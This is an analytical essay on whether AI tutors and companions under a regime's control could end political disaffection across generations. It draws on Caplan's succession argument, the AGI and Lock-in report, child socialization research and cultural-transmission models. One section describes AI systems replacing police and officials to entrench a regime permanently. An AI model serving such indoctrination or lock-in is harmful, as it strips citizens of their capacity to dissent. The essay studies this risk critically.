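# Whether AI Education and Companions Could Pass a Regime's Ideology to Every New Generation

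## The claim and what it requires

Political socialization is the process by which people, mostly when young, acquire political values, loyalties and habits. It happens in every society through parents, teachers, friends and the media, and most of it is unplanned. Indoctrination is a narrower process in which a regime deliberately tries to make people hold beliefs that support it, and keeps out or discredits rival views. The Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Maoist China all attempted it on a national scale. Each had to start again with every new cohort (the people born, or entering school, in the same period), because a new cohort arrives with no political beliefs.

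Children now also learn from conversational AI systems. An AI tutor is a system of this kind that teaches a student and adapts to the student's work. An AI companion is one designed for a continuing personal relationship with its user. Whoever controls the underlying model has a lot of influence over what the system tells a child, and governments are bringing AI into schools, including in China under the "AI + Education" plan. Could a regime use these systems, together with control of other information, to pass on its ideology so completely that nobody grows up wanting to oppose it?

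### A strong claim and a weak one

Disaffection is the loss or absence of belief that the regime deserves to rule. A citizen who has privately given up on the Party is disaffected even if she never says so and still marches in every parade. Thinking that a policy such as the harvest quotas is stupid does not count as disaffection if the citizen still considers the Party legitimate.

The strong claim is that disaffection never arises if AI systems under a regime's control shape people's upbringing. The weak claim is that disaffection becomes rarer, comes later in life, or is less informed, so that people who feel something is wrong have little idea of the alternatives.

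Suppose a country has ten million children in each year's cohort, and an AI-directed upbringing wins the sincere loyalty of 99.9 percent of them. The weak claim would be true by a wide margin, but the strong claim would be false, because ten thousand people in each cohort would not believe. Whether they matter depends on who they are and whether they can find one another. One of them might end up running the country, and much of the historical argument depends on that possibility.

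### Belief, compliance and ignorance

If every pupil in a classroom gives the approved answer, an inspector would record the same result for all of them. Some may believe the answer. Others may doubt it but give it anyway because they fear the consequences of honesty. Social scientists call this preference falsification. Still others may have no conviction either way and have never encountered another account of how a country could be run.

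These outcomes differ in how well they survive changing conditions. Outward compliance lasts only as long as the penalties do, and it can collapse quickly once people discover how many of their neighbours were also pretending. A radio broadcast or a trip abroad can end ignorance of alternatives. Sincere belief is the most durable because believers who hear a rival view already have reasons to reject it, though prolonged bad experience may weaken it. The strong claim requires either sincere belief or ignorance that is never disturbed, and evidence that people express approved views doesn't establish either one.

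Rulers have trouble telling these states apart too. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, raises the worry that better lie detection would let a regime screen out anyone who is not a true believer. It also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who classifies unrecoverable dystopias by whether the people living in them want them. He calls the enforced kind, which a regime imposes on people who don't want it, the most familiar. A society in which the strong claim held would fall into a different category, because its members would endorse their government if asked.

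### Caplan on why totalitarian regimes softened

Later writers on long-lasting totalitarianism tend to start from an argument by the economist Bryan Caplan. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a collection on global catastrophic risks, Caplan (2008) treats the survival of such regimes largely as a problem of succession.

Caplan opens *The totalitarian threat* by saying that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. The main function of the rest was to turn normal human beings, with their selfish concerns, into willing servants of their rulers. People do not want to change that much, so the rulers threatened them, and made the threats credible by carrying them out on a massive scale. The official ideology had to be "all-embracing", meaning that it suppressed competing ideologies and values. The strong claim challenges the premise that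 the state must remake people against their will. If the claim is right, a child taught by the state's tutor from the age of four would have no earlier self to give up.

In excerpts from the draft that he posted on the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether regimes with such ambitions were short-lived by nature or by accident. War ended Hitler's regime. The Soviet Union and China changed from within, as new leaders loosened the systems they had inherited. Internal killing fell sharply after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the explanation, these successors learned how much better off people were in non-totalitarian countries, which showed them another way to govern and gave them a reason to try it.

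A regime might respond by shutting its future leaders off from such news. Caplan argues that it would then face what he calls the totalitarian dilemma. A regime must manage succession to last, but if it seals off its rising officials while freer states exist, it will fall dangerously behind its rivals. If it lets them look abroad, what they see will demoralize them. He concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps to solve the succession problem, and the great political danger is movement towards world government, which would leave officials no freer states to compare with their own. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more, and repeated that figure on Econlib (2008). A later version of the 80,000 Hours profile puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent,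 using a calculation it describes as highly simplified. Both figures rest largely on judgement.

In a passage that he reprints in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, on his newsletter Bet On It, Caplan also imagines a technologically advanced regime that breeds loyal citizens in test tubes and raises them in state "orphanages". He says the odds of a closet sceptic reaching the top would soon be extremely small. The AI version of the idea relies on upbringing alone. But Caplan includes genetics because he thinks political orientation has a significant genetic component. If he is right, some children will lean towards doubt whatever their tutor tells them, which counts against the strong claim as it stands.

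### Did the successors lose their faith, or never have it?

The history is less settled than the argument implies, and Caplan himself has explained it in more than one way. Caplan (2010) attributes the Soviet collapse to "half-hearted Communists like Gorbachev" who were unwilling to commit mass murder. He thinks a Stalin in the same position would have killed a few million people and stayed in power. On this account, the regime was most stable when its leaders were most brutal, and the population's beliefs hardly mattered.

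Caplan later offered an explanation based on selection in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*. He argues that revolutions bring bloodthirsty true believers to the top, while stable regimes attract "slightly squeamish risk-averse opportunists", who vastly outnumber the believers after two generations. He counts Gorbachev as mostly an opportunist of this kind, who did not see how dangerous his reforms were until only a return to mass murder could have saved his power.

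This affects what an AI tutor would have to do. If officials start out as believers and lose their faith because of what they see in the West, better teaching and tighter control of information might keep them believing. But if careerists rise because the system rewards people for saying the right things, the problem is how officials are promoted, and childhood instruction would fix it only if it also removed careerism.

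Gorbachev's record does not fit the opportunist label well. According to The Nation's *Mikhail Gorbachev’s New Thinking*, he sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1978 that described the collective-farm system as an "internal colony" exploited by Soviet power. A cautious careerist would not have put that on paper. The Soviet leadership therefore had a written warning of a future leader's doubts and kept promoting him anyway. The memorandum does not necessarily make him disaffected in the sense used here, since he could have thought the farms unjust and socialism worth saving.

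An essay in The New York Review of Books uses generational differences to explain why China's aged leaders suppressed the students in 1989 while Gorbachev tried reform. Gorbachev, a fourth- or fifth-generation leader, was born after the Bolsheviks seized power in 1917, so his whole education took place under Soviet rule. When he took office, he found that his country had lost a sixty-year competition with the West. Seven decades of control over schools and the press did not keep him from concluding that the system needed drastic change.

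Some of the softening may have been luck rather than a trend. Joseph Torigian, a scholar of Soviet and Chinese elite politics, agrees that the struggles after Stalin and Mao produced more reform-minded leaders. But in *A Hard Act to Follow*, a podcast episode about his book, Torigian (2023) disagrees with the conventional account of how Khrushchev and Deng won power. The book's title, *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, suggests what he thinks mattered. If these factors decided the struggles, a more hardline leader with more prestige might have won, and the link between a new generation and softer rule would be weaker than Caplan's argument requires. North Korea also fits that argument poorly. The Kim family has passed power from father to son, and had ruled for 76 years by the time of the later 80,000 Hours profile.

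The argument rests on two large countries and a handful of successions. It makes a decent case that the beliefs of a few hundred people near the top can matter more than everyone else's, and that comparing their countries with freer ones weakened those beliefs. It leaves open whether ordinary citizens believed in the ideology.

### What *AGI and Lock-in* says would change

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider the same history in relation to AI in their report *AGI and Lock-in* (2023, first released in 2022). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years, but they say little about how likely anyone is to build them.

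Sceptics can object that no state has come close to such permanence. In response, the report considers whether each cause of past instability would persist. One cause is foreign intervention, under which the report includes Caplan's point that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system when they saw that people elsewhere were "richer and happier". Another is rebellion from within. The two that bear on generations are ageing and death, and technological or social change that favours new values.

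Death replaces the people who hold a state's values. For an authoritarian regime, this is the succession problem. In a democracy, younger voters continuously replace older ones, and *AGI and Lock-in* adds that people's values may also shift as they age. The size of the effect is disputed. Caplan regards succession as by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. *AGI and Lock-in* contrasts this with a then-unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if ageing disappeared. The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Most dictators lose power to coups and rivals long before they reach old age, so ending ageing would add little to the average time in power, but that average doesn't measure how far a regime's ideology moves when a Stalin or a Mao does die in office.

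New technology can change values even in people already alive. Agriculture brought larger groups together and favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that this source of change will end once all major technologies exist, or sooner if one coalition is so dominant that no invention could give anyone else the advantage.

AI most directly changes the part about death. AGI systems would not age, and their owners could store copies in many places, so the argument does not depend on medicine ending human ageing, though that might happen too. According to the report, for most of history people could preserve what they knew only by handing it down from one generation to the next, which introduced errors. Writing helped, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem they never faced. A stored AI system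 could answer such a question, and could give the same answer a thousand years later.

None of this shows that people would stay loyal. In the scenario that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, the institution lasts because AI systems do the work that soldiers, police and officials do now, and a disaffected population lacks the means to act. Every generation might lose faith in the regime without changing who rules. The strong claim is about what people believe, and it depends on a smaller point in the report. A regime's human teachers come from successive generations, each with its own experience and doubts, while the same AI tutor could in principle teach every generation.

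The qualifier "in principle" matters because, as the report acknowledges, people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling one another. AI systems may also hold their values as humans seem to, spread across many habits of thought, in which case new experience could shift them. The report proposes remedies such as resetting systems to a tested state, having one system check another, taking a majority vote among many copies, and shielding them from inputs that might destabilize them. According to the report, it is more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift with these remedies, though this part of the case is less certain than the part about storing information.

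*AGI and Lock-in* remarks that an institution need not be perfectly stable at the outset, since it could achieve a few decades of stability and use that time to secure more. The same reasoning connects the weak claim to the strong one, because a regime that only made disaffection rarer might gain the time to improve its methods.

### The steps the strong claim needs

For disaffection never to arise, all of the following must hold, and hold for everyone.

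1. Children absorb the doctrine. They have to believe it, and go on believing it when a parent or grandparent tells them otherwise at home.
2. Adults keep it. Belief formed at school has to survive the first corrupt official, the lost job and the war that goes badly.
3. Each new cohort matches the last. A small loss in every generation would add up, and the founders' enthusiasm is hard to reproduce in people who never saw the founding.
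4. Outside information does not undo it. Caplan's dilemma applies here, since a regime that wants to keep pace with freer rivals has to let at least some of its people study them.
5. The AI system stays faithful to the doctrine. This is partly an engineering problem and partly a political one, because rulers revise doctrine. A tutor still teaching Mao's economics in Deng's China would have been turning pupils against their own government.

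A partial failure at any of these steps would refute the strong claim, but not necessarily the weak one. The following sections examine the steps in order, starting with how children acquire political values, then covering how persuasive AI systems are, how children use them and what governments are doing with them.

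## How children and adolescents acquire political values

Nearly everything a young child believes about politics comes from what other people say. A six-year-old can't check whether her country's last war was just or whether the president is a good man, so her beliefs depend on whom she trusts.

### Whom young children believe

Psychologists study this as selective trust. Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris ran a typical experiment with three- and four-year-olds in 2004. Two adults named objects the child already knew. One named them correctly, and the other made mistakes, such as calling a ball a shoe. Each then gave a different made-up name to an object the child had never seen, and the child chose which name to use. Children who had noticed which adult made the mistakes usually used the other adult's word.

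Kathleen Corriveau and Harris (2009) found that children aged three to five at first preferred a teacher from their own nursery to one they had never met. When the familiar teacher made mistakes, the older children shifted away from her, but the three-year-olds mostly did not. With Maria Fusaro, they also found that preschoolers would rather believe an adult who had agreed with a group than one who had dissented from it.

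Young children therefore don't believe everything they are told, but their main safeguard is noticing when someone is wrong, which they can do about balls and shoes but not about a doctrine. A teacher who is reliably right about spelling and sums earns trust that may carry over into history lessons, where pupils can't check what she says. A machine that is right about sums might earn the same trust. A grandfather who doubts the doctrine is easier for a child to trust because he is familiar, but less convincing because he is the only one who disagrees.

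### Affection for the leader, and how it fades

In the early 1960s researchers surveyed about 12,000 American schoolchildren in grades two to eight, roughly ages 7 to 14. Robert Hess and Judith Torney published one analysis in 1967, and David Easton and Jack Dennis another in 1969. The youngest children knew government mainly as a few people, above all the president and the policeman, and thought of the president as a kind man who wanted to help them. Older children paid more attention to voting and to institutions such as Congress. Easton and Dennis thought this early warmth helped keep a political system stable, because people who had felt it as children would put up with a bad government without rejecting the system itself.

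Hess and Torney credited the family with this first attachment to the country, but considered the public school the most important and effective instrument of political socialization in the United States. Jennings and Niemi (1966) wrote in *Family Structure and the Transmission of Political Values* that if the school matters that much, a government could use education as "the major instrument for the manipulation of new generations".

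Not every child idealizes the leader. *The Malevolent Leader* (1968), by Dean Jaros, Herbert Hirsch and Frederic Fleron, found that children in a poor part of Appalachian Kentucky had a much less flattering view of the president. During the Watergate scandal, Christopher Arterton found that primary-school children near Boston had turned sharply against the president. The children were too young to follow the hearings in detail and had probably picked up the mood from adults and television.

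Where the affection does form, it tends to fade as children become able to distinguish the man from the office, and both from what they have heard about them. Joseph Adelson and Robert O'Neil (1966) asked 120 young people aged 11 to 18 to imagine a thousand people founding a new society on a Pacific island. The 11-year-olds talked about particular persons and had trouble seeing what a law might do for the community as a whole. Most of the 15-year-olds could see this, and the oldest also appealed to general principles. This suggests that a regime teaching its doctrine to 11-year-olds mostly teaches them words and feelings, and that once they are old enough to follow the reasoning behind the doctrine, they can also follow an argument against it.

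### What parents pass on

The main evidence on parents comes from a survey in the spring of 1965. University of Michigan interviewers questioned 1,669 final-year pupils at 97 American secondary schools, and at least one parent of 94 percent of them. The sample excluded about a quarter of the age group, who had already dropped out. The political scientists M. Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi paired pupils with their parents and calculated how strongly their answers were correlated. The table gives the results as tau-b, a correlation for ranked answers in which 0 means no relationship and 1 means the rankings match perfectly.

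| Attitude | Parent–child correlation |
|---|---|
| Party identification | .47 |
| Whether the federal government should integrate schools | .34 |
| Whether the Bible is literally true | .30 |
| Whether schools may hold prayers | .29 |
| Feelings towards Catholics | .28 |
| Whether an elected Communist should take office | .13 |
| Cynicism about national government | .12 |
| Feelings towards big business | .08 |
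| Whether people may speak publicly against religion | .05 |

Even on party, only 59 percent of pupils were in the same broad camp as their parent (Democrat, Republican or independent), though just 7 percent had crossed from one party to the other. Correlations on other political questions were much lower. Jennings and Niemi explain this pattern by the signals children receive. A party has a name, it comes up at every election, and most parents know which one they prefer. Few families discuss whether an elected Communist should be allowed to take office, and parents who are unsure of their own opinion give their children little to copy. Church membership, on which 74 percent of pairs agreed, also fits the explanation, because churchgoing children repeat the behaviour every week with their families.

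Rebellion accounts for little of the disagreement. About 38 percent of the pupils reported important disagreements with their parents, and fewer than 15 percent of those said the disagreement was about politics or social questions. Parents and pupils were probably unaware of most of their differences.

The result for cynicism matters most to a regime that worries about doubting parents. About 21 percent of parents, but only 5 percent of pupils, fell into the most cynical of six categories. Among children of the most cynical parents, 34 percent were in the two most trusting categories, compared with 52 percent among children of the least cynical. Parents passed on a little of their distrust of the government, but most of their children trusted it anyway. Jennings and Niemi thought the school was largely responsible, since civics lessons glorified the American system and avoided its failings,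 but they did not test that explanation in this analysis. They also expected cynicism to rise sharply once the pupils entered the adult world. When researchers interviewed the same people again in 1973, their trust had fallen sharply, but they had lived through the Vietnam War by then, so growing up may not have been the cause.

A parent and child may agree because they got their views from the same neighbours or newspaper. Pete Hatemi, a political scientist at Penn State, makes this objection in PsyPost's *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children*. He says researchers have treated the correlation as evidence of transmission. Jennings and Niemi had acknowledged the problem, and noted that weak correlations are easier to interpret than strong ones because they show with some assurance that parents passed on little. The low figure for cynicism is therefore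 more reliable evidence about transmission than the high figure for party.

Jennings, Laura Stoker and Jake Bowers revisited the study in 2009. Interviewers had questioned the children of the 1965 pupils in 1997, which allowed a comparison across three generations. Parents still passed on party preference and other prominent, much-discussed attitudes best. Transmission was stronger where parents cared about politics and gave consistent signals, an effect the 1966 analysis had looked for but not found. People who had adopted their parents' views early also changed less as young adults.

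Political talk at home can also lead children away from their parents' views later. The Effingham Herald's *Where do we get our politics?* relays a report in The Atlantic that children from homes with frequent political discussion keep discussing politics after they leave, encounter new viewpoints and often adopt them. It also cites a finding by the political scientist Christopher Ojeda that children were more likely to take on the beliefs of parents who gave them more social support. If frequent political instruction by the state has the same effect as discussion at home, it might produce adults who are unusually interested in other people's politics, though this would harm the regime only if they met people who disagreed with it.

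Friends become more influential as parents' influence declines. In the 1930s Theodore Newcomb followed students at Bennington, a mostly liberal women's college in Vermont. Many students from conservative families moved left while there, and most were still on the left when researchers traced them decades later. But the students had chosen Bennington, so the college's own effect is hard to isolate. The news media's influence is even harder to isolate, because parents, teachers and friends all pass on what they have read or watched.

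### What twins add

Parents also pass on genes. Researchers estimate how much genes matter to political attitudes by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home, so if identical twins are more alike politically, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes. In the simplest version, heritability (the share of the differences between people that is associated with genetic differences) is twice the gap between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. For example, if identical twins correlate at .65 on an attitude and fraternal twins at .40, heritability is .50, shared upbringing accounts for .15, and the remaining .35 covers measurement error and experiences the twins did not share. The method assumes that families and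 friends treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their politics, and critics doubt this assumption.

John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing applied this reasoning to American twins in 2005. They attributed roughly half of the variation in a broad index of conservatism to genes and much less to shared upbringing. Shared upbringing mattered more than genes for party identification, which fits the finding that children learn party labels at home. Hatemi and colleagues (2009) then compared twins of different ages. They found almost no genetic influence on political attitudes before about the age of 20, and the family environment explained most of the resemblance between twins up to that age. Genetic influence appeared once the twins were old enough to have left home. A regime that tested its pupils at 16 might therefore wrongly conclude that its teaching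 had overcome their temperaments, because the genetic influence might not appear until a few years later.

Heritability describes differences between people under the conditions they live in. It does not limit how far a change in those conditions can move everyone, so it constrains a teacher less than the word suggests. Height is highly heritable, yet South Koreans are much taller than their great-grandparents were, largely because they eat better. Uniform schooling could likewise move a whole cohort towards the regime while leaving some of its members more inclined to doubt than others. Those remaining differences are a bigger problem for the strong claim than for the weak one, and to that extent twin studies support Caplan's suspicion that upbringing alone would leave some sceptics.

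But inherited temperament does not have to work against a government. Sam McFarland, Vladimir Ageyev and Marina Abalakina studied authoritarian attitudes in the last years of the Soviet Union. They found that Russians who scored high on authoritarianism tended to support communist ideas of equality, while Americans who scored high tended to reject them. People inclined to defend convention seem to defend whatever conventions they grew up with.

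### The impressionable years

According to the impressionable-years hypothesis, political attitudes change most easily in adolescence and early adulthood and are steadier afterwards. There are two main alternatives. *Opening "Openness to Change"* describes the persistence hypothesis as the view that what people learn before adulthood is largely immune to later change. According to the lifelong-openness view, people keep adjusting their attitudes to events throughout adulthood.

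How much work a regime has to do depends on which hypothesis is right. If values formed in childhood persist, it could concentrate on young children and do less as they grow older. If people remain open to change throughout life, it would have to keep reinforcing its ideology in adults. Under the impressionable-years hypothesis, the dangerous period for the regime comes when pupils are leaving school and home.

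*How are an individual's political values formed?* (2026) singles out a 1989 paper by Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin as an especially interesting test of the impressionable-years hypothesis. Krosnick and Alwin used American election surveys that interviewed the same people several times, and estimated how much attitudes really changed at each age after allowing for careless or inconsistent answers. Attitudes were least stable among the youngest adults, then quickly became more stable and remained so, which supported the hypothesis over the view that attitudes harden gradually throughout life. Later researchers have reported that openness to change rises again in old age. None of this research covers children, because election surveys only interview adults.

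Young adults appear to give new information more weight than older people do. They also go through more events that could change their views, such as a first job or a move to a new city, so *Opening "Openness to Change"* studies reactions to Watergate, an event to which Americans of all ages were exposed. Young people still reacted more strongly.

Researchers differ on when the sensitive period occurs. The 2026 commentary puts it at ages 18 to 25, after most people have left school. *Generational Memory and the Critical Period* (Schuman and Corning, 2012) uses a wider window that begins in later childhood.

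Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach (2021), in *The Great Society, Reagan’s Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting*, estimated the weight of each age separately. To do so they had to get round an old statistical problem. A person's birth year is always the survey year minus his or her age, so no amount of survey data can by itself divide a difference in voting between ageing, the times and the generation. They replaced the bare fact of belonging to a generation with a running total of the political events its members had lived through:

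$$\text{generational effect} = \Omega \sum_{i=1}^{a} w_i \, x_{c+i}$$

Here *c* is the voter's birth year and *a* is the voter's current age. The term *x* measures how favourable each year was to the Republicans, calculated as the president's approval rating minus 50, with the sign reversed if he is a Democrat. The weight *w* is how much a year matters when the voter is aged *i*, and Ω scales the effect up or down for different groups of voters. Eisenhower's 71 percent approval in 1960 counts as +21, and Kennedy's 88 percent in 1961 as −38. Both years have very little weight for a voter born in 1959, who was a toddler at the time, but the weight is close to its peak for someone born in 1943, who was 17 and 18.

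The model was fitted to 215,693 survey responses from the presidential elections between 1960 and 2016. The weight it gives to political events is almost zero in infancy, peaks between the ages of 14 and 24, and returns to zero only at around 60. Events at about 18 matter nearly three times as much as events later in life, and a generation's preferred party is almost fixed by 40. Among white voters outside the South, the model explains 59 percent of the variation in voting, compared with 29 percent for a simpler model without the generational part.

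Ghitza and colleagues inferred how much political events at early ages matter from how people voted decades later, not from interviews with children. The generational effect was less than half as strong among minority voters as among white voters. Ghitza and colleagues speculate that it was weaker because Black voters were consistently Democratic across generations and because some immigrants had spent their teens in another country.

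Later events could offset even a strong early impression. White voters born in 1952 grew up under Kennedy and Johnson and moved steeply towards the Democrats between about 9 and 14, but roughly 25 years of events that mostly favoured the Republicans brought their presidential preferences back to neutral. The model tracks political events and how the public judged them, but doesn't measure what schools taught. A teenager who has been told for ten years that the government is wise can still experience a recession at 18, which may contradict that teaching. Few American teenagers saw the Iran hostage crisis for themselves, so a state that controlled the news could have changed the impression it left. Such a state would have more difficulty explaining away shortages that people could see in shops.

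### Do the findings carry over to autocracies?

Most of this research comes from the United States, and much of it is fifty or sixty years old. The findings about young children's trust and the growth of abstract reasoning are the most likely to hold elsewhere, because they concern how minds develop. The findings about party identification generalize poorly. Democratic and Republican parents disagree within a system they both accept, whereas a one-party state demands loyalty to the system itself. Jennings and Niemi deliberately left basic loyalty to the regime out of their comparison, so their correlations are little help in predicting how a parent's disaffection would pass to a child.

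Their explanation suggests that the state would have the advantage in a closed society, because children absorb clear and frequent signals and the state sends most of those. Parents who doubt the doctrine have good reason to hide their doubts from a seven-year-old who might repeat them at school. Families that share a regular practice, such as churchgoing, would probably pass on more than families that only hold a private opinion.

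Tests of the impressionable years hypothesis outside the United States have given mixed results. James Tilley (2002) found that Britons who came of age in the 1920s, 1950s and 1980s, when the Conservatives were dominant, were more inclined to support them. In Algeria, which spent its first decades of independence under one-party rule, Mark Tessler, Carrie Konold and Megan Reif (2004) found that the circumstances in which people grew up had no strong lasting effect on most generations, with exceptions for particular attitudes. Preference falsification could also hide differences between generations in surveys in such countries, if people of every age give the safe answer.

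## A simple model of how values pass between generations

A correlation between parents' and children's values describes how values pass from one generation to the next. A regime that wants to last needs to know what happens over many generations, because small gains and losses compound.

Models of how values pass between generations separate the influences on a child by source. Vertical transmission comes from the child's parents, while oblique transmission comes from other adults, such as teachers. *When to retire* (2026), a paper on the evolution of teaching, notes that oblique teaching accounts for much of what people learn after early childhood, and that modern societies have made it a full-time occupation.

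### The basic equation

The geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman built early models of this kind. The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier added parents' decisions to these models in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (2001).

Their population contains two types of people, *i* and *j*, and each adult has one child. A parent of type *i* passes on his or her values directly with probability $d_i$. If the parent fails, the child copies an adult drawn at random from the whole population. Let *q* be the share of adults who are type *i*. A child of a type-*i* parent becomes type *i* with probability $d_i + (1 - d_i)q$, because the random adult may hold the parent's values anyway. A child of a type-*j* parent becomes type *i* only if the parent fails and the random adult is type *i*, which has probability $(1 - d_j)q$.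 Weighting the two cases by the number of families of each type gives the share in the next generation:

$$q' = q\,[d_i + (1 - d_i)q] + (1 - q)(1 - d_j)q$$

This simplifies to

$$q' = q + q(1 - q)(d_i - d_j)$$

The type whose parents succeed more often becomes a larger share of the population. Suppose the population is evenly split, and type-*i* parents succeed 60 percent of the time and type-*j* parents 50 percent. Type *i* then rises from 50 to 52.5 percent in one generation. If the success rates never change, type *j* eventually dies out, even if the gap between the two rates is very small.

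### Why small groups can last

In Bisin and Verdier's model the success rates do change, because parents choose how hard to try. Parents judge their children's lives by their own values, an assumption Bisin and Verdier call imperfect empathy, so they want children who share those values. But effort takes time and money. Parents in a large majority can make less effort than parents in a small minority, because the random adult will probably teach the child the majority's values.

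If the cost of effort rises with its square, the best choice for a type-*i* parent is

$$d_i = (1 - q)\,\Delta V_i$$

where $\Delta V_i$ measures how much the parent would mind having a child of the other type. Economists call this quantity intolerance. They call the pattern cultural substitution, because families do less when society does the work for them.

Suppose loyal parents have an intolerance of 0.6, dissenting parents have an intolerance of 0.2, and dissenters make up 1 percent of the population. Dissenting parents then pass on their values directly about 20 percent of the time, while loyal parents do so less than 1 percent of the time because they make little effort. The dissenters' share rises to about 1.2 percent in the next generation. As it keeps rising, dissenting parents make less effort and loyal parents make more. The two success rates become equal when dissenters reach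 25 percent, which is their intolerance divided by the sum of both groups' intolerances. The population approaches that share from any starting mix that includes both types. *Cultural transmission, socialization and the population dynamics of multiple-trait distributions* (Bisin, Topa and Verdier, 2009) extended the result to many groups. It found that populations concentrated in a single group were generally unstable and that the more intolerant groups tended to survive.

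This result would make unanimity hard for a regime to reach, but it depends on the assumption about effort. Bisin and Verdier give a counterexample in which a child adopts the parent's view directly only if another adult, drawn at random, shares it. Parents in a tiny group then gain almost nothing from effort. With the same intolerances as before, the dissenters would die out if they started at any share below 75 percent. Political doubt may well work this way, since preschoolers prefer to believe adults who agree with a group.

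A minority's values can also die out because people misjudge how common their own values are. Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, describe a model of such misjudgments by Sebastiano Della Lena and Fabrizio Panebianco. If parents in the majority underestimate their group's size by enough, they work so hard to pass on their values at home that a small minority's values disappear. By that logic, a regime might benefit from convincing loyal parents that its opponents are more numerous than they are.

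Imperfect empathy is the assumption I would doubt first in a dictatorship.

A mother who dislikes the regime may still prefer that her son believe in its ideology, since believers are safer and get better jobs. Bisin and Verdier's survey covers a related model by Francesco Giavazzi and colleagues (2019), in which parents also care how useful their values will be to the child. In that model, whether a minority assimilates depends partly on how much its children would gain by joining the majority. A state that controls university places and careers can make that gain very large.

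### Tests of the prediction

The model predicts that minorities try harder to pass on their values at home, and harder still when schools push against those values. In *Backlash*, the political scientist Vasiliki Fouka (2016) tested the second prediction using American states that barred German from their schools after the First World War. People of German descent affected by the bans were less likely to volunteer in the Second World War, and more likely to marry within their ethnic group and to give their children decidedly German names. In later slides, Fouka (2023) presents evidence that parents used Sunday schools and church to replace what the schools had stopped teaching.

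Evidence on religion supports the first part of the prediction. In *Beyond the Melting Pot* (2000), Bisin and Verdier argue that minorities search harder for spouses from their own group and spend more on their children's upbringing. In 2004, Bisin, Giorgio Topa and Verdier fitted a model of this kind to American survey data. They found that the observed marriages and children's religions were consistent with Protestants, Catholics and Jews strongly preferring that their children share their faith.

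Other results are mixed. *Cultural Transmission and Socialization Spillovers in Education* applied a similar model to how education is passed on to American adolescents. Less educated parents fit the substitution pattern, but highly educated parents made more effort when their children spent more time with others from similar families. Fouka also notes that language policies in schools have sometimes made populations more uniform.

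None of these studies measured disaffection under a dictatorship. German-American parents could legally and openly use a church, where their children met other adults who shared the parents' views. A family that privately despises the ruling party may have no such institution and no like-minded adults for its children to meet.

*Resisting Education* (Carvalho, Koyama and Williams, 2024) adds a school system that teaches an official set of values to the Bisin–Verdier framework. In this model, if families can resist only by getting less education, the state can eliminate the alternative values, however weakly its schools teach the official ones. If families can also offset school with religious classes, other media or teaching at home, the state cannot eliminate those values. Teaching the official values more forcefully may even backfire, because dissenting families respond by doing more to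 offset it. The result is stronger when communities can set up their own schools.

### Adding a state and adult experience

In a harsher case, the state supplies all influence beyond the family, so the random adult in Bisin and Verdier's model always teaches loyalty. The following extension illustrates this case and is not part of their work. Its numbers are invented to show how the parts interact and are not estimates for any country.

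Let *x* be the share of people who are disaffected, and *d* the chance that a disaffected family passes on its view. If the family fails, the child becomes loyal. With no other source of disaffection, the next generation's share is simply

$$x' = d\,x$$

The disaffected share of the population is multiplied by *d* each generation. If half the population starts out disaffected and *d* is 0.5, the share falls to 25 percent, then 12.5, and is below 0.05 percent after ten generations. However hard disaffected parents try, they cannot replace the children they lose, because children of loyal families never copy them. In the original model, a minority could grow by gaining children from other families.

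People can also lose faith without help from their parents, perhaps after an unjust arrest or a lost war. Let *e* be the chance that a child of loyal parents becomes disaffected through experience. Then

$$x' = d\,x + e(1 - x)$$

The share stops changing when $x' = x$. Solving for that value gives

$$x^* = \frac{e}{1 - d + e}$$

The last column of the table applies the result to a cohort of ten million.

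| Chance that the family passes it on (*d*) | Chance that experience creates it (*e*) | Long-run disaffected share | People per cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 9.1% | 909,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 5.3% | 526,000 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 4.8% | 476,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 1.0% | 99,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.55% | 55,000 |

Weakening the family helps the regime only up to a point. Cutting *d* from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces disaffection from 9.1 to 5.3 percent, but eliminating the family's influence altogether would remove only another half a percentage point, because experience would still produce disaffection. Cutting *e* to a tenth of its value while leaving families alone reduces disaffection much further, from 9.1 to 1.0 percent.

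The regime may gain little from attacking the family. In the United States, parents' cynicism about government correlates only weakly with their children's, which suggests that *d* can be low without any effort by the state, though cynicism is not the same as disaffection.

Family influence has more effect on how quickly the disaffected share approaches its long-run floor. The distance from that floor is multiplied by $d - e$ each generation. If 50 percent of the population starts out disaffected, with *d* at 0.5 and *e* at 0.05, the share falls to 27.5 percent after one generation, 17.4 after two and 12.8 after three. With *d* at 0.1 and the same *e*, it falls to 7.5 percent after one generation and 5.4 after two. A new regime facing a hostile population therefore has more reason to weaken families than one that has ruled for a century.

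In the equation, experience affects only the children of loyal parents. If it also affected children whom disaffected parents failed to persuade, the first figure in the table would rise from 9.1 to 9.5 percent, so this simplification makes little difference.

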